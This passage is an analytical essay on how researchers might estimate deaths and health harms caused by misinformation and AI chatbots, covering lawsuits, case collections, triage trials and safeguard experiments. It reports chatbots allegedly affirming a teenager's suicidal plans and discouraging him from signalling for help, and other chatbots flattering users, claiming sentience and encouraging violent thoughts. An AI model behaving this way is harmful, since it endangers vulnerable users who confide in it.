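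Other versions strayed further from the study. The Big Issue's *Fact/Fiction* quotes a headline in the *Sun* that blamed the 800 deaths on fake news "such as cow dung 'cures'". The fact-checking charity Full Fact pointed out that the study had not tried to measure deaths worldwide, Press Gazette reported. Full Fact also said that the Iranian deaths may have had other causes, according to the Society of Editors' *Full Fact* (2020). The World Health Organization's *Fighting misinformation in the time of COVID-19, one click at a time* nevertheless gave the figure as a global estimate.

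Researchers repeated similar claims with different death counts. Sui and Zhang (2021), in *Determinants of the Perceived Credibility of Rebuttals Concerning Health Misinformation*, attribute more than 600 Iranian deaths to the mistaken belief that alcohol protects against the virus. *The Role of Social Media in Health Misinformation and Disinformation* cites 264 deaths and says social media played a role. The counts probably differ because they come from different stages of the outbreak, but a reader who saw all three could easily mistake them for independent findings.

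False cures may still have killed 800 or more people worldwide. Islam and colleagues also mention 30 deaths in Turkey linked to similar rumours, and nobody has systematically counted such deaths across countries.

### What conversation logs add

Investigators might have known much more about the Iranian patients' motives if the patients had asked a chatbot whether alcohol cures COVID-19. A chatbot log preserves the exact words of a conversation, their order and usually their timing. It can show who first raised a subject, how the replies changed over several months, and whether the user reported acting on them.

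Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, describes the best-known case. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and later confided in it. His family says he was using it for about four hours a day by March 2025. He died by suicide in April, and his parents sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, in August.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT acted as their son's "suicide coach". Court records include replies that affirmed his thoughts, gave him information he could use to plan his death and offered help with a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions so that someone would try to stop him, the chatbot advised him not to.

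OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied responsibility. It argued that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken terms of use that prohibit using it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that the family had quoted his chats selectively. The company gave the full transcripts to the court under seal, so outsiders cannot check how representative the published excerpts are.

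Much of what the two sides assert could be true at once. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still encourage a user in other replies. The earlier risk factors make it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but they would rule it out as a cause only if Adam would have died at the same time anyway. Many people with such risk factors never die by suicide. The advice against leaving a sign matters to this question because, if he had left one, his family might have found it and intervened.

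Even a complete chat log could not show whether the user would have died without the chatbot. It also leaves out what happened away from the screen, such as a conversation with a friend or a bad day at school. Messages that grow darker over several months may mean that the chatbot was making the user worse, that an existing illness was progressing, or both.

Seven other parties sued OpenAI in November 2025, and their claims included wrongful death and negligence. In 2024, a parent had sued Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot Character.AI, over the death of a 14-year-old boy. The company denied the allegations. All these cases were still pending in December 2025. By October 2026, OpenAI faced more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

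Lawsuit outcomes will be an imperfect guide to causation. Companies can settle without accepting blame, and some courts ask only whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. Even a verdict for the Raines would add to a count of chatbot harms rather than deaths from misinformation, because their main complaint is that the chatbot encouraged and assisted their son.

### Three collections of cases

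Researchers cannot tell from a single case whether others are similar, so they have started to collect cases. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, searched Google News for reports of psychiatric crises linked to chatbots. They found 71 articles about 36 cases, published in English or French between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation. Nineteen of 21 articles about minors reported a death, as did 17 of 35 about adults.

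The review's abstract describes the 61 as cases, but there were only 36 cases in total, so these percentages must be shares of articles, which can differ widely from shares of cases. If one suicide gets 20 articles and ten hospitalisations get one article each, two thirds of the articles are about suicide but only one of the 11 cases is a suicide.

The articles also contained little of the evidence needed to judge causation. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61, and police or medical documents in only one. Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned alternative explanations, and more than half gave no information about the person's earlier mental health. At least 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Journalists can get names, documents and a story from a lawsuit, so deaths that lead to lawsuits are much more likely to appear in such a review.

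*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have suffered emotional harm linked to AI. Removing duplicates and unusable responses left 185 reports, 95 from users themselves and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs in 50 of those. More than half of the 185 mentioned social isolation, 17% mentioned the loss of a job, and four described a suicide.

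People who were unharmed had no reason to fill in the form, so the 55% rate of delusions cannot be generalized to all chatbot users. All four suicides were necessarily reported second-hand, and the share mentioning isolation differed by 54 percentage points between reports from users and reports from other people, so a different mix of respondents would have changed the totals even if the underlying harms had been the same. The clinicians agreed only moderately on which reports described delusions, since they had short written accounts and could not examine anyone.

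*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses much richer data on far fewer people. The Stanford-led team analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users, whom they found through a survey, the Human Line Project and journalists. One of the users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. With the help of a language model, the researchers labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as delusional. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and showed signs of sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement, in more than 80%. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

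The researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion, so all 19 users in the study showed them. They also had no comparison group of ordinary users, so the study cannot show whether sycophancy is more common in conversations that end badly. If 80% of replies to people who want help with a cover letter are just as flattering, flattery alone cannot explain why some users become delusional. The hundreds of thousands of messages came from only 19 people, so a few heavy users could account for many of the results.

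Moore and colleagues also found that conversations tended to go on much longer after a message expressing romantic interest or friendship. Such messages may keep people talking, but people already attached to a chatbot are also more likely to send them and to keep chatting.

### Why reports do not give a rate

A rate calculated by adding these cases together and dividing by the number of users would count some people more than once, because two of the studies recruited through the same support group and some of the 19 users had already appeared in prominent news stories.

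Incident databases have the same problem. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news about harm from AI and uses AI to write the descriptions. One entry, *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions*, lists the study of 19 users as a separate incident. According to its description, the chatbots "materially contributed" to the harms, a stronger causal claim than a study without a comparison group can support.

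Another entry, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth*, combines several lawsuits with opinion pieces, a news story about leaked chats and the same fact-checking report from two television stations. The number of entries is not a count of victims, because one entry can cover many people and the same person can appear in many entries. The OECD notes that the information does not represent its official views.

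Removing duplicate reports does not account for deaths that were never reported. Suppose a database contains 60 reports covering the deaths of 40 people. If half of all such deaths reach the news, there were 80 in total, but if only 1 in 50 does, there were 2,000. The database cannot show which total is closer, because a family may never discover that a relative was confiding in a chatbot, or may choose not to tell anyone.

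A rate also needs a denominator. Dividing the 36 cases in the press by the 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week, according to Morrin and colleagues, gives one case per 25 million users. But the cases involve several chatbots and come from a few months of news in two languages, while ChatGPT's users live all over the world. Most users probably never discuss anything personal with a chatbot, so the risk among those who do could be much higher. Even a perfect count of deaths among users would include people who would have died by suicide anyway.

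Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In the reports to the Human Line Project, the harm most often began between April and September 2025. This peak could be due to an update that made one of OpenAI's models too sycophantic, as the company acknowledged in April. It could also reflect when the group collected these reports, from August 2025 to February 2026. People may have been less likely to report older harms, and some of those harmed in the winter would not have reported it before collection ended.

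Collections of cases are still useful for finding problems nobody was looking for. Doctors have long used reports of unexpected reactions to detect possible side effects of medicines, then tested the link with better data. A company that finds a log in which its chatbot encourages a suicidal user can fix the fault without knowing how common it is.

Researchers can also use cases to decide what to measure. Moore and colleagues suspect that safeguards weaken in long conversations, which researchers can test by giving chatbots the same message early and late in a conversation. To investigate the peak in 2025, OpenAI could compare its users' conversations in the weeks before and after the April update, including those of the many users who never reported harm.

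## Estimating the effect of chatbots on health across a population

An estimate of chatbots' effect on deaths across a population has to start with the number of users who would have died anyway, which collections of cases cannot show. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 746,000 people died by suicide worldwide in 2021. Divided by today's population of about 8.2 billion, that is 9.1 deaths per 100,000 people a year. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly all of whom presumably use ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had no effect on these users and their suicide rate matched the world average, about 109,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or 2,100 each week.

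The calculation assumes that the 2021 figure is complete and still roughly right, and that users resemble the rest of the world in age, sex, country and mental health. The resemblance is not entirely accurate. For example, young children rarely use chatbots and almost never die by suicide, so leaving them out raises the expected rate. Belli and colleagues also report more than 48,000 suicides in the United States in 2024, or about 14 per 100,000 people. At that rate, 3,300 weekly users would die by suicide each week. If users had half the world average risk, about 1,050 would.

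Under any of these assumptions, many people would die soon after using ChatGPT even if it were harmless, and some would have told it how they felt. The 36 cases that journalists reported over a few months are therefore compatible with a chatbot that raises the suicide rate, lowers it or has no effect on it. A 1% change in users' risk would mean about 21 more or fewer deaths a week.

### What OpenAI's 0.15% measures

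OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week (The Daily Aus, *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week*). Another 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The three groups overlap, so their totals can't be added.

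These figures measure how many users appear to be in distress. The 0.15% would be the same whether ChatGPT had talked all 1.2 million people out of suicide or made them all worse. It could rise if the chatbot improved and more people therefore trusted it enough to confide in it.

The figure is also an uncertain measure of distress. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially and that detecting rare conversations means accepting some false positives. Suppose 1,000 of every million users express real suicidal intent, and a detection system finds 800 of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of the other 999,000, or about 700 people. The system would flag about 1,500 users, or 0.15% of the total, almost half of them wrongly, and would miss 200 who did express suicidal intent. People who never mention their suicidal thoughts to the chatbot don't appear in the data.

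Few of the people flagged in any week die by suicide that week. At the world average suicide rate, about 1,400 of 800 million users would die each week. Even if all 1,400 were among the 1.2 million people flagged, about one in 860 flagged people would die.

OpenAI also tested how well its models respond to suicidal users. In more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new version of GPT-5 complied with the company's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to make the model fail, and it states that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million, which gives 108,000, would therefore not show how many people receive a bad reply each week. What counts as a bad reply is also partly a matter of judgement, since the clinicians who graded replies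 for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Distressed people seek out chatbots

One way to estimate chatbots' effect on suicide is to compare people who confide in them with people who don't. The main obstacle is confounding, because distress makes people more likely both to confide in a chatbot and to die by suicide.

A hypothetical population of one million shows how misleading the comparison can be. In this population, chatbots have no effect on anyone.

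| | People | Share who confide in a chatbot | Suicides per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 100,000 | 50% | 50 |
| Everyone else | 900,000 | 10% | 5 |

More than a third of the 140,000 people who confide in a chatbot are distressed, so the group's suicide rate is 21 per 100,000, compared with 7.6 among everyone else. The relative risk is about 2.8. Using this figure in the formula for the attributable fraction would attribute 20% of all suicides, or 19 of the 95 each year, to chatbots, even though chatbots caused none of them.

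Researchers could adjust for distress if they could measure it well, but psychiatric diagnoses would capture only part of it. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving clinical care, and the most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people. Psychologists regard feeling like a burden as a contributor to suicidal desire, so this reason for using a chatbot is also a risk factor for suicide. Medical records rarely mention it, and two patients with the same diagnosis could differ greatly in how much of a burden they feel.

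The same objection applies to correlations in the existing research. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that people with signs of dependency on chatbots also have more mental health symptoms. Dependency could cause the symptoms, or people with symptoms could be more likely to become dependent.

Selection may be weaker for delusions than for suicide. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), Etienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line Project, says that only about 5% of the conversations in the project's collection that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone seeking therapy. If most of these users came for help with work, they did not choose the chatbot because they were ill. But people can be vulnerable without seeking therapy, and Brisson acknowledges that those who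 send in their stories are not typical users.

### What people would have done without a chatbot

Even a perfect adjustment for distress would not show what the chatbot replaced. A mediocre chatbot reply may be worse than talking to a friend but better than talking to no one. Varadarajan and colleagues' finding makes it hard to tell which comparison is right, because someone who avoids burdening friends may have stopped talking to them because a chatbot was available, or may never have intended to talk to them.

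The alternative to a chatbot is easier to study for general health advice. KFF's *1 in 5 Who Use AI for Health Cite Affordability and Access* (2026) found that about 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year, and 16% for mental health. KFF later found that 29% use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. PBS reports that younger and poorer adults were more likely to say they used AI because they could not afford or get an appointment. Without a chatbot, they may have used a search engine or nothing.

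Others use chatbots to supplement a doctor. Gallup and the non-profit West Health surveyed more than 5,500 US adults between October and December 2025 (West Health, 2026). *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that 59% of those who used AI for health information did research with it before seeing a doctor, but that about 14 million adults had skipped a visit after using it. The survey also contains evidence of benefit, since 22% believed that AI had helped them identify a health concern sooner, according to FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions*.

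These survey answers cannot be converted directly into harm or benefit. Skipping a doctor's visit could be fatal for someone with chest pain but saves time and money for someone with a cold. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* cites a KFF poll in which about 42% of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional, but many of their questions may not have needed one. Respondents are also guessing what would have happened without AI. Someone who says they skipped an appointment because of AI may have been unable to afford it, and someone who credits AI with finding a problem early might have noticed it the following week.

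### Deaths prevented

An estimate of a chatbot's net effect on deaths has to subtract the deaths it prevents from the deaths it causes. Suppose a chatbot leads 100 users to suicide in a year and dissuades 300 others. Its net attributable deaths are −200, and banning it would result in 200 more deaths if nothing else would have dissuaded the 300. But better safeguards could save up to 100 lives. Reporting only the net figure would hide these preventable deaths, while reporting only the 100 deaths would make a ban look beneficial.

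There is some evidence that chatbots prevent suicides. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty of them (3%) wrote that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. None of the students had been asked about this directly, so the true share could be higher. But the thirty were judging what would have happened without Replika, and suicidal thoughts often pass without leading to an attempt. A survey of current users also can't include anyone who died.

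Patient records have the opposite bias, because clinicians are more likely to write down a problem than a helpful conversation. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues in Denmark searched the records of almost 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found mentions in the records of 126 patients and judged that chatbot use may have harmed 38 of them, including 11 with delusions and 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another 32 seemed to have used chatbots constructively, such as for company or to talk through a problem. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so these figures are not rates of harm and benefit. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that mentions of potentially harmful use rose over time, which could reflect more harm, more use or more clinicians asking. Østergaard still considers the evidence strong enough to call chatbots risky for people with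 severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

Randomised trials avoid the selection problem but have so far provided little evidence about suicide. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Varadarajan and colleagues note that clinical trials of chatbots have reduced symptoms in people with mild to moderate problems. However, these trials used chatbots built for therapy and tended to exclude people at high risk. Many people in a crisis use general-purpose chatbots instead.

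A trial that excludes people with recent suicidal thoughts could find a benefit on average but miss most of the harm. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants with and without such thoughts reported similar benefits, but those with them described more replies that could facilitate harm and more reliance on AI. However, the survey included only people who had used AI for support, and those with suicidal thoughts may have raised more dangerous subjects.

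### Lay people using chatbots for medical decisions

Medical advice is easier to test than emotional support, because doctors can agree in advance on the right answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally consult, which for most of that last group was internet search or their own knowledge. Participants imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios, named conditions that might explain them, and chose among five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

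The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. Among people using the same models, fewer than 34.5% named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right response. The control group was significantly better than these users at naming conditions and about as good at choosing a response.

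The transcripts show two reasons for this. Users often left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only partial information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but many users did not include it in their answer. The advice was also sometimes dangerously inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

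The control group is the most valuable part of this trial for estimating harm because it shows what people do without a chatbot. The result suggests that these models had little effect on how well people decided where to seek care. But with 600 responses in each group, the trial could have missed any one model improving or worsening those decisions by about 5 percentage points. All three models are also now old, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing information.

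In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a smaller effect of the same kind from a German trial. They gave 600 people symptom descriptions written by real patients. Participants chose the right level of care 54.8% of the time before reading ChatGPT's advice and 54.2% after. Advice from Ada, a symptom-assessment app, raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%. Participants read a results screen and did not chat, so missing information cannot explain why ChatGPT failed to help.

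Lay people often misjudge when to seek care, even without AI. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found that lay people were 47.3% to 62.4% accurate and language models 57.8% to 76.0%. A person who died after following a chatbot's bad advice might therefore have made the same decision without it. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models and found no overall improvement in newer models. The best was 74% accurate.

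### From wrong advice to deaths

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they should have gone to hospital at once. The 64 responses came from only four patient descriptions, each presented in 16 versions that varied details such as race and sex. The two descriptions of asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The system made no such error in a further 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies.

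The rate also depends on the format of the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six other models on the same four descriptions, without the 16 variations. In the original format, which made the models choose one of four letters and forbade clarifying questions, they underestimated the emergency in 17% of responses. When they could answer freely, the rate was 50%, but every one of those errors was advice to seek care the same day, which the scoring counted as less than an emergency. Much of the free-text advice also told patients to go to hospital if they noticed a further symptom. A real user could check for that symptom and reply, but a test with a single message can't measure what happens next.

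To convert such a rate into a number of deaths, researchers would need to know how many people consult a chatbot in an emergency, how many of them follow bad advice when they would otherwise have gone to hospital, and how many of those die because of the delay. They would also need to know how many people go to hospital because of good advice when they would otherwise have stayed at home, and how many of those survive as a result.

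Suppose a million people with an emergency consult a chatbot in a year. Suppose also that one in ten of those who receive bad advice stays at home because of it, and that 1% of people who wrongly stay at home die as a result. The table shows the net effect at each of the two error rates, depending on how many people who receive good advice would otherwise have stayed at home.

| Emergencies underestimated | Deaths caused | Net deaths if 10% would have stayed at home | Net deaths if 2% would have stayed at home |
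|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 520 | 40 more | 424 more |
| 17% | 170 | 660 fewer | 4 more |

The same chatbot can cause hundreds of deaths or prevent hundreds, depending on how people act on its advice, which none of the tests measured. Surveys give only limited evidence of this. PBS reports that about a third of recent users trusted health advice from AI, a third distrusted it and a third did neither, but people don't always act on the views they give pollsters. Bean and colleagues recorded what people said they would do in an imaginary illness, which is closer to the evidence needed. The risk of dying from a delay in care is probably the easiest quantity to estimate, because hospitals record when patients arrive and whether they survive, although the risk varies greatly between conditions.

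### What national statistics can detect

A large effect on suicide should show up in national death statistics, but a small one won't. Suppose that 40% of Americans use chatbots and that this raises their risk of suicide by 1%. With 48,000 suicides a year, the increase is 48,000 × 0.4 × 0.01, or about 190 deaths a year. Mills Rodrigo cites a survey in which 52% of Americans used chatbots weekly, which would raise the estimate to about 250.

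The number of suicides would vary from year to year by chance even if nothing about the country changed. This variation is typically about 220, the square root of the total, so an increase of 190 is smaller than the random variation in a single year. Users' risk would have to rise by a little over 2% to add 430 deaths, which is about the most that chance alone usually produces.

Real changes in the suicide rate also make an effect harder to detect. Varadarajan and colleagues note that the US rate rose by 37% between 2000 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed. That is an average of 1.8% a year, or about 850 deaths a year at today's level. The causes of that rise, whatever they were, could hide an effect several times larger than 190 deaths a year. More years of data would help only with random variation. Over ten years, the extra deaths would add up to 1,900, well above the random variation of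 about 700, but nobody can predict how many suicides there would have been without chatbots to within 1,900 deaths.

National figures could also conceal severe harm to a small group. If heavy chatbot use tripled the suicide risk of 1% of Americans, and their risk had previously been average, about 960 more people would die each year. This would raise the national total by 2%, roughly as much as it changed in an ordinary year in the early 2000s. Statistics by age would make the harm easier to detect if it were concentrated in a group such as teenagers, who account for a small share of all suicides.

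The statistics are more useful for ruling out extreme claims. If chatbots doubled the risk of suicide for 40% of the population, there would be 19,200 additional suicides a year. That increase would be hard to miss unless something else was reducing suicides at the same time.

### Product changes and randomised safeguards

Better estimates will probably come from comparing users whose chatbots behave differently for reasons unrelated to the users' own distress, as in the natural experiments with television channels. Companies create such differences whenever they release a product change to some users before others.

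OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026) announced Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. The feature lets adults nominate a friend or relative, whom the company may alert if its automated systems and trained reviewers find signs of serious self-harm risk. OpenAI introduced it gradually. If the order in which users received it was unrelated to their risk, researchers could compare suicide attempts among users who already had it with attempts among those still waiting.

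People who sign up for the feature have at least one person they trust, which probably lowers their risk already, so researchers would have to compare everyone who had access, including people who never nominated anyone, with people who did not have access. This makes the measured effect smaller. If 10% of users signed up and the feature prevented 20% of their suicide attempts, attempts would fall by only 2% among all users with access, assuming that those who signed up had average risk. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many people.

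Safeguards may also fail, as Chakarian (2026) reported of a related feature in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. Researchers would therefore need records of which alerts the company sent. Otherwise, they might conclude that alerts don't work when in fact nobody had received one.

Researchers can also compare consecutive versions of a model. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts and then refused help up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended outside help at first. Once the user refused, the least persistent stopped doing so almost immediately, while the most persistent nearly always continued through all ten refusals. In all five cases where the researchers tested two consecutive versions,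 the newer one persisted less, and in two OpenAI models persistence fell by about half.

When users moved from an older version to a newer one, the chatbot's response to a refusal changed measurably. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot's persistence makes people more likely to seek help, and a user who has said no nine times may leave. A new version also changes many other things, so a before-and-after comparison would measure the combined effect of all the changes.

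Comparing states with different chatbot laws may be of limited use for estimating the effect of chatbots on health. California has required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services since January 2026, and other states have adopted different rules at different times. But Nepal and colleagues found that all 17 chatbots they tested already recommended help after a first disclosure. If companies use the same model everywhere, the law may make little difference to what users in California see.

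A company could avoid most of these problems by randomising safeguards. For example, when a user refuses a referral, one version of the chatbot could repeat the referral and another could ask what makes seeking help difficult. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, only 2% of the chatbot replies urging outside help asked about such barriers.

Suicide is so rare that a trial of this kind would have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference, researchers would need about 940 suicides in total, which at the world average rate means following more than 9 million people for a year. ChatGPT has enough users for a trial of that size, but university trials are far smaller. Suicide attempts are much more common. Belli and colleagues cite 2.2 million in the United States in 2024, or about 650 per 100,000 people, and at that rate around 130,000 participants would be enough. A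 trial restricted to users who had mentioned suicidal thoughts could be smaller still.

Such trials would estimate the effect of a safeguard, not the total number of deaths that chatbots cause. To estimate that total, researchers would have to randomise chatbot use itself, as in the trial with word games, and it would be difficult to persuade thousands of people to give up chatbots for a year. A company or regulator could still act on the results of a safeguard trial.

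Tests with simulated users cannot replace these trials. Belli and colleagues measure how chatbots respond to 100 invented people at different levels of suicide risk, which is useful for finding dangerous replies before a product is released. But Varadarajan and colleagues write that no evaluation of this kind has been shown to predict outcomes for real people at high risk. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated users did better than human users, and their results corresponded only weakly to the human results.

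### Linking conversations to health records

Researchers who run trials or compare users need to find out what happened to people after their conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI usually doesn't know whether the users whose messages it holds later went to hospital or died, and health agencies don't know which of the people who died had been confiding in a chatbot. Researchers could ask users for permission to link their conversations to their medical and death records.

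Researchers would have to ask people in advance for consent to study their chatbot conversations, because they can't get it from people who have died. If a million Americans agreed, about 140 would die by suicide in a year at the national rate, and there would be about 6,500 attempts. For each person who made an attempt, researchers could compare the chatbot's replies in the preceding week with its replies in earlier weeks. This controls for lasting differences between people but not for changes within one person, such as an illness that gets worse.

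Researchers can check for bias by comparing outcomes that a chatbot can't have affected, much as vaccine studies compare deaths from other causes. If people who confide in chatbots had already made more suicide attempts than other people in the year before they first used one, the two groups differed from the start. In a staggered rollout of a suicide safeguard, users with and without the safeguard should be admitted to hospital for appendicitis at the same rate. A difference would suggest that the groups were not comparable or that the record linkage had worked better for one than the other.

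Volunteers may not resemble other users. People who are ashamed of their conversations, or afraid that a doctor or employer might see them, are less likely to volunteer, and they may include those at greatest risk. In a randomised trial this affects only how widely the result applies, but it could also bias a comparison between volunteers who confided in a chatbot and those who didn't.

### Who holds the data

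Chatbot companies hold nearly all the conversations, and outside researchers mostly depend on conversations that users donate. Mills Rodrigo describes the Human Line Project's collection of almost 450 stories as the largest not hidden by a company, and blames much of the gap in knowledge on the companies' deliberate secrecy.

OpenAI's published percentages are a start, but outsiders can't check the classifier that produced them, and the company warns that future figures may not be comparable because its definitions will change. A company also has an interest in what a study of its own product finds. Independent researchers could reduce this conflict of interest if they published their analysis plan before seeing the data and had the right to publish whatever they found.

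Governments can compel companies to disclose some information. Several US states subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into user safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). California's law on companion chatbots also requires reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. A subpoena may uncover internal studies or specific failures, but investigators gather evidence for a case rather than a representative sample of users.

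Privacy is a legitimate reason not to publish conversations. Removing a name does little to disguise someone who has described a job, a marriage and an illness over several months. An independent body could match the conversations to health records on a secure computer and release only totals. Danish law allowed Østergaard and colleagues to search psychiatric records without asking each patient, but they could not share the data or describe individual cases in detail. Chat logs contain much that people would never tell a doctor, so many users would reasonably expect researchers to ask before using them.

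Ethics also limits what researchers can randomise. They can't give suicidal users replies they believe to be dangerous in order to count the deaths. They can compare two safeguards when experts disagree about which is better, or randomise the order in which users receive a new one if the company can't introduce it for everyone at once. Researchers also need a plan for helping participants whose messages show that they are in immediate danger, even though intervening might reduce the difference the trial was designed to measure.

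## Estimating harm from AI-generated posts, images and video

Outsiders can see public posts more easily than private chatbot replies, but estimating the harm from AI-generated posts takes two steps that are not needed for other misinformation. Researchers have to establish whether AI generated the content and ask what people would have seen without it.

### What viewers would have seen instead

Suppose a million people watch an AI-generated video claiming that a herbal supplement can replace a prescribed medicine, and 100 of them stop taking the medicine and fall ill as a result. Suppose also that, without this video, 90% of its viewers would have seen an equally persuasive human-made video making the same claim. Then 90 people would have fallen ill anyway, so the use of AI caused only 10 of the 100 illnesses caused by the false claim.

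The human-made version may be more or less persuasive than the AI version. If *s* is the share of viewers who would otherwise have seen it, then:

Harm due to AI = views × (effect of AI version − *s* × effect of human-made version)

The table applies this to the 100 illnesses.

| Effect of human-made version, relative to AI version | *s* = 90% | *s* = 50% | *s* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 28 | 60 | 92 |
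| 100% | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| 120% | −8 | 40 | 88 |

When most viewers would have encountered the claim anyway, a small difference in persuasiveness greatly affects the harm estimate. An AI video can even reduce harm if it replaces something more convincing, as in the bottom left cell.

The value of *s* is hard to observe because it concerns posts that people did not see, and it depends on the kind of content. Anyone can type a false rumour about a new tax, so AI adds little. Faking a real professor's endorsement of a supplement used to require an impersonator or a skilled editor. Without AI, viewers might have seen an unknown influencer recommend the same product instead, probably less persuasively.

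### 112 fact checks from Britain

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) assesses the potential harm of 112 items that Full Fact checked between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers, from Full Fact and the University of Westminster, included every item they found in which AI might have played a role. Full Fact had stated unequivocally that AI was involved in 33 of the items and called it almost certain in another 13. For the remaining 66, it used weaker wording or did not assess the likelihood.

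Confirmed or suspected AI content made up 24% of Full Fact's checks in this period, compared with 8% a year earlier. If we count only the 33 unequivocal cases, the share falls to about 7%. The rise may partly reflect better detection tools or more interest in AI among fact-checkers. It also does not necessarily mean that false claims became more common, because people may have used AI to make fakes they would otherwise have made by hand.

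To judge potential harm, the researchers asked three questions about each item. Would someone who believed it misunderstand something important? Did enough people believe it to cause a particular harm? Did those people have the means and the motivation to act on it? Earlier research also had to show that similar claims had caused similar harm. By these criteria, 46 items had substantive potential to cause or contribute to harm, and 66 had little or none. (This split is unrelated to the one between stronger and weaker evidence of AI, although the numbers happen to match.)

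| Why an item had little or no potential for harm | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It was only narrowly inaccurate | 17 | A fake image of Nicolás Maduro in US custody, when he really was in custody |
| Acting on it would have had no serious consequences | 19 | A supercar left untouched by the Los Angeles fires |
| Too few people believed it | 24 | A cruise ship dumping sewage, which most commenters recognised as fake |
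| Believers lacked the means or motivation to act | 6 | A video of Hurricane Melissa, believed mostly by people far from its path |

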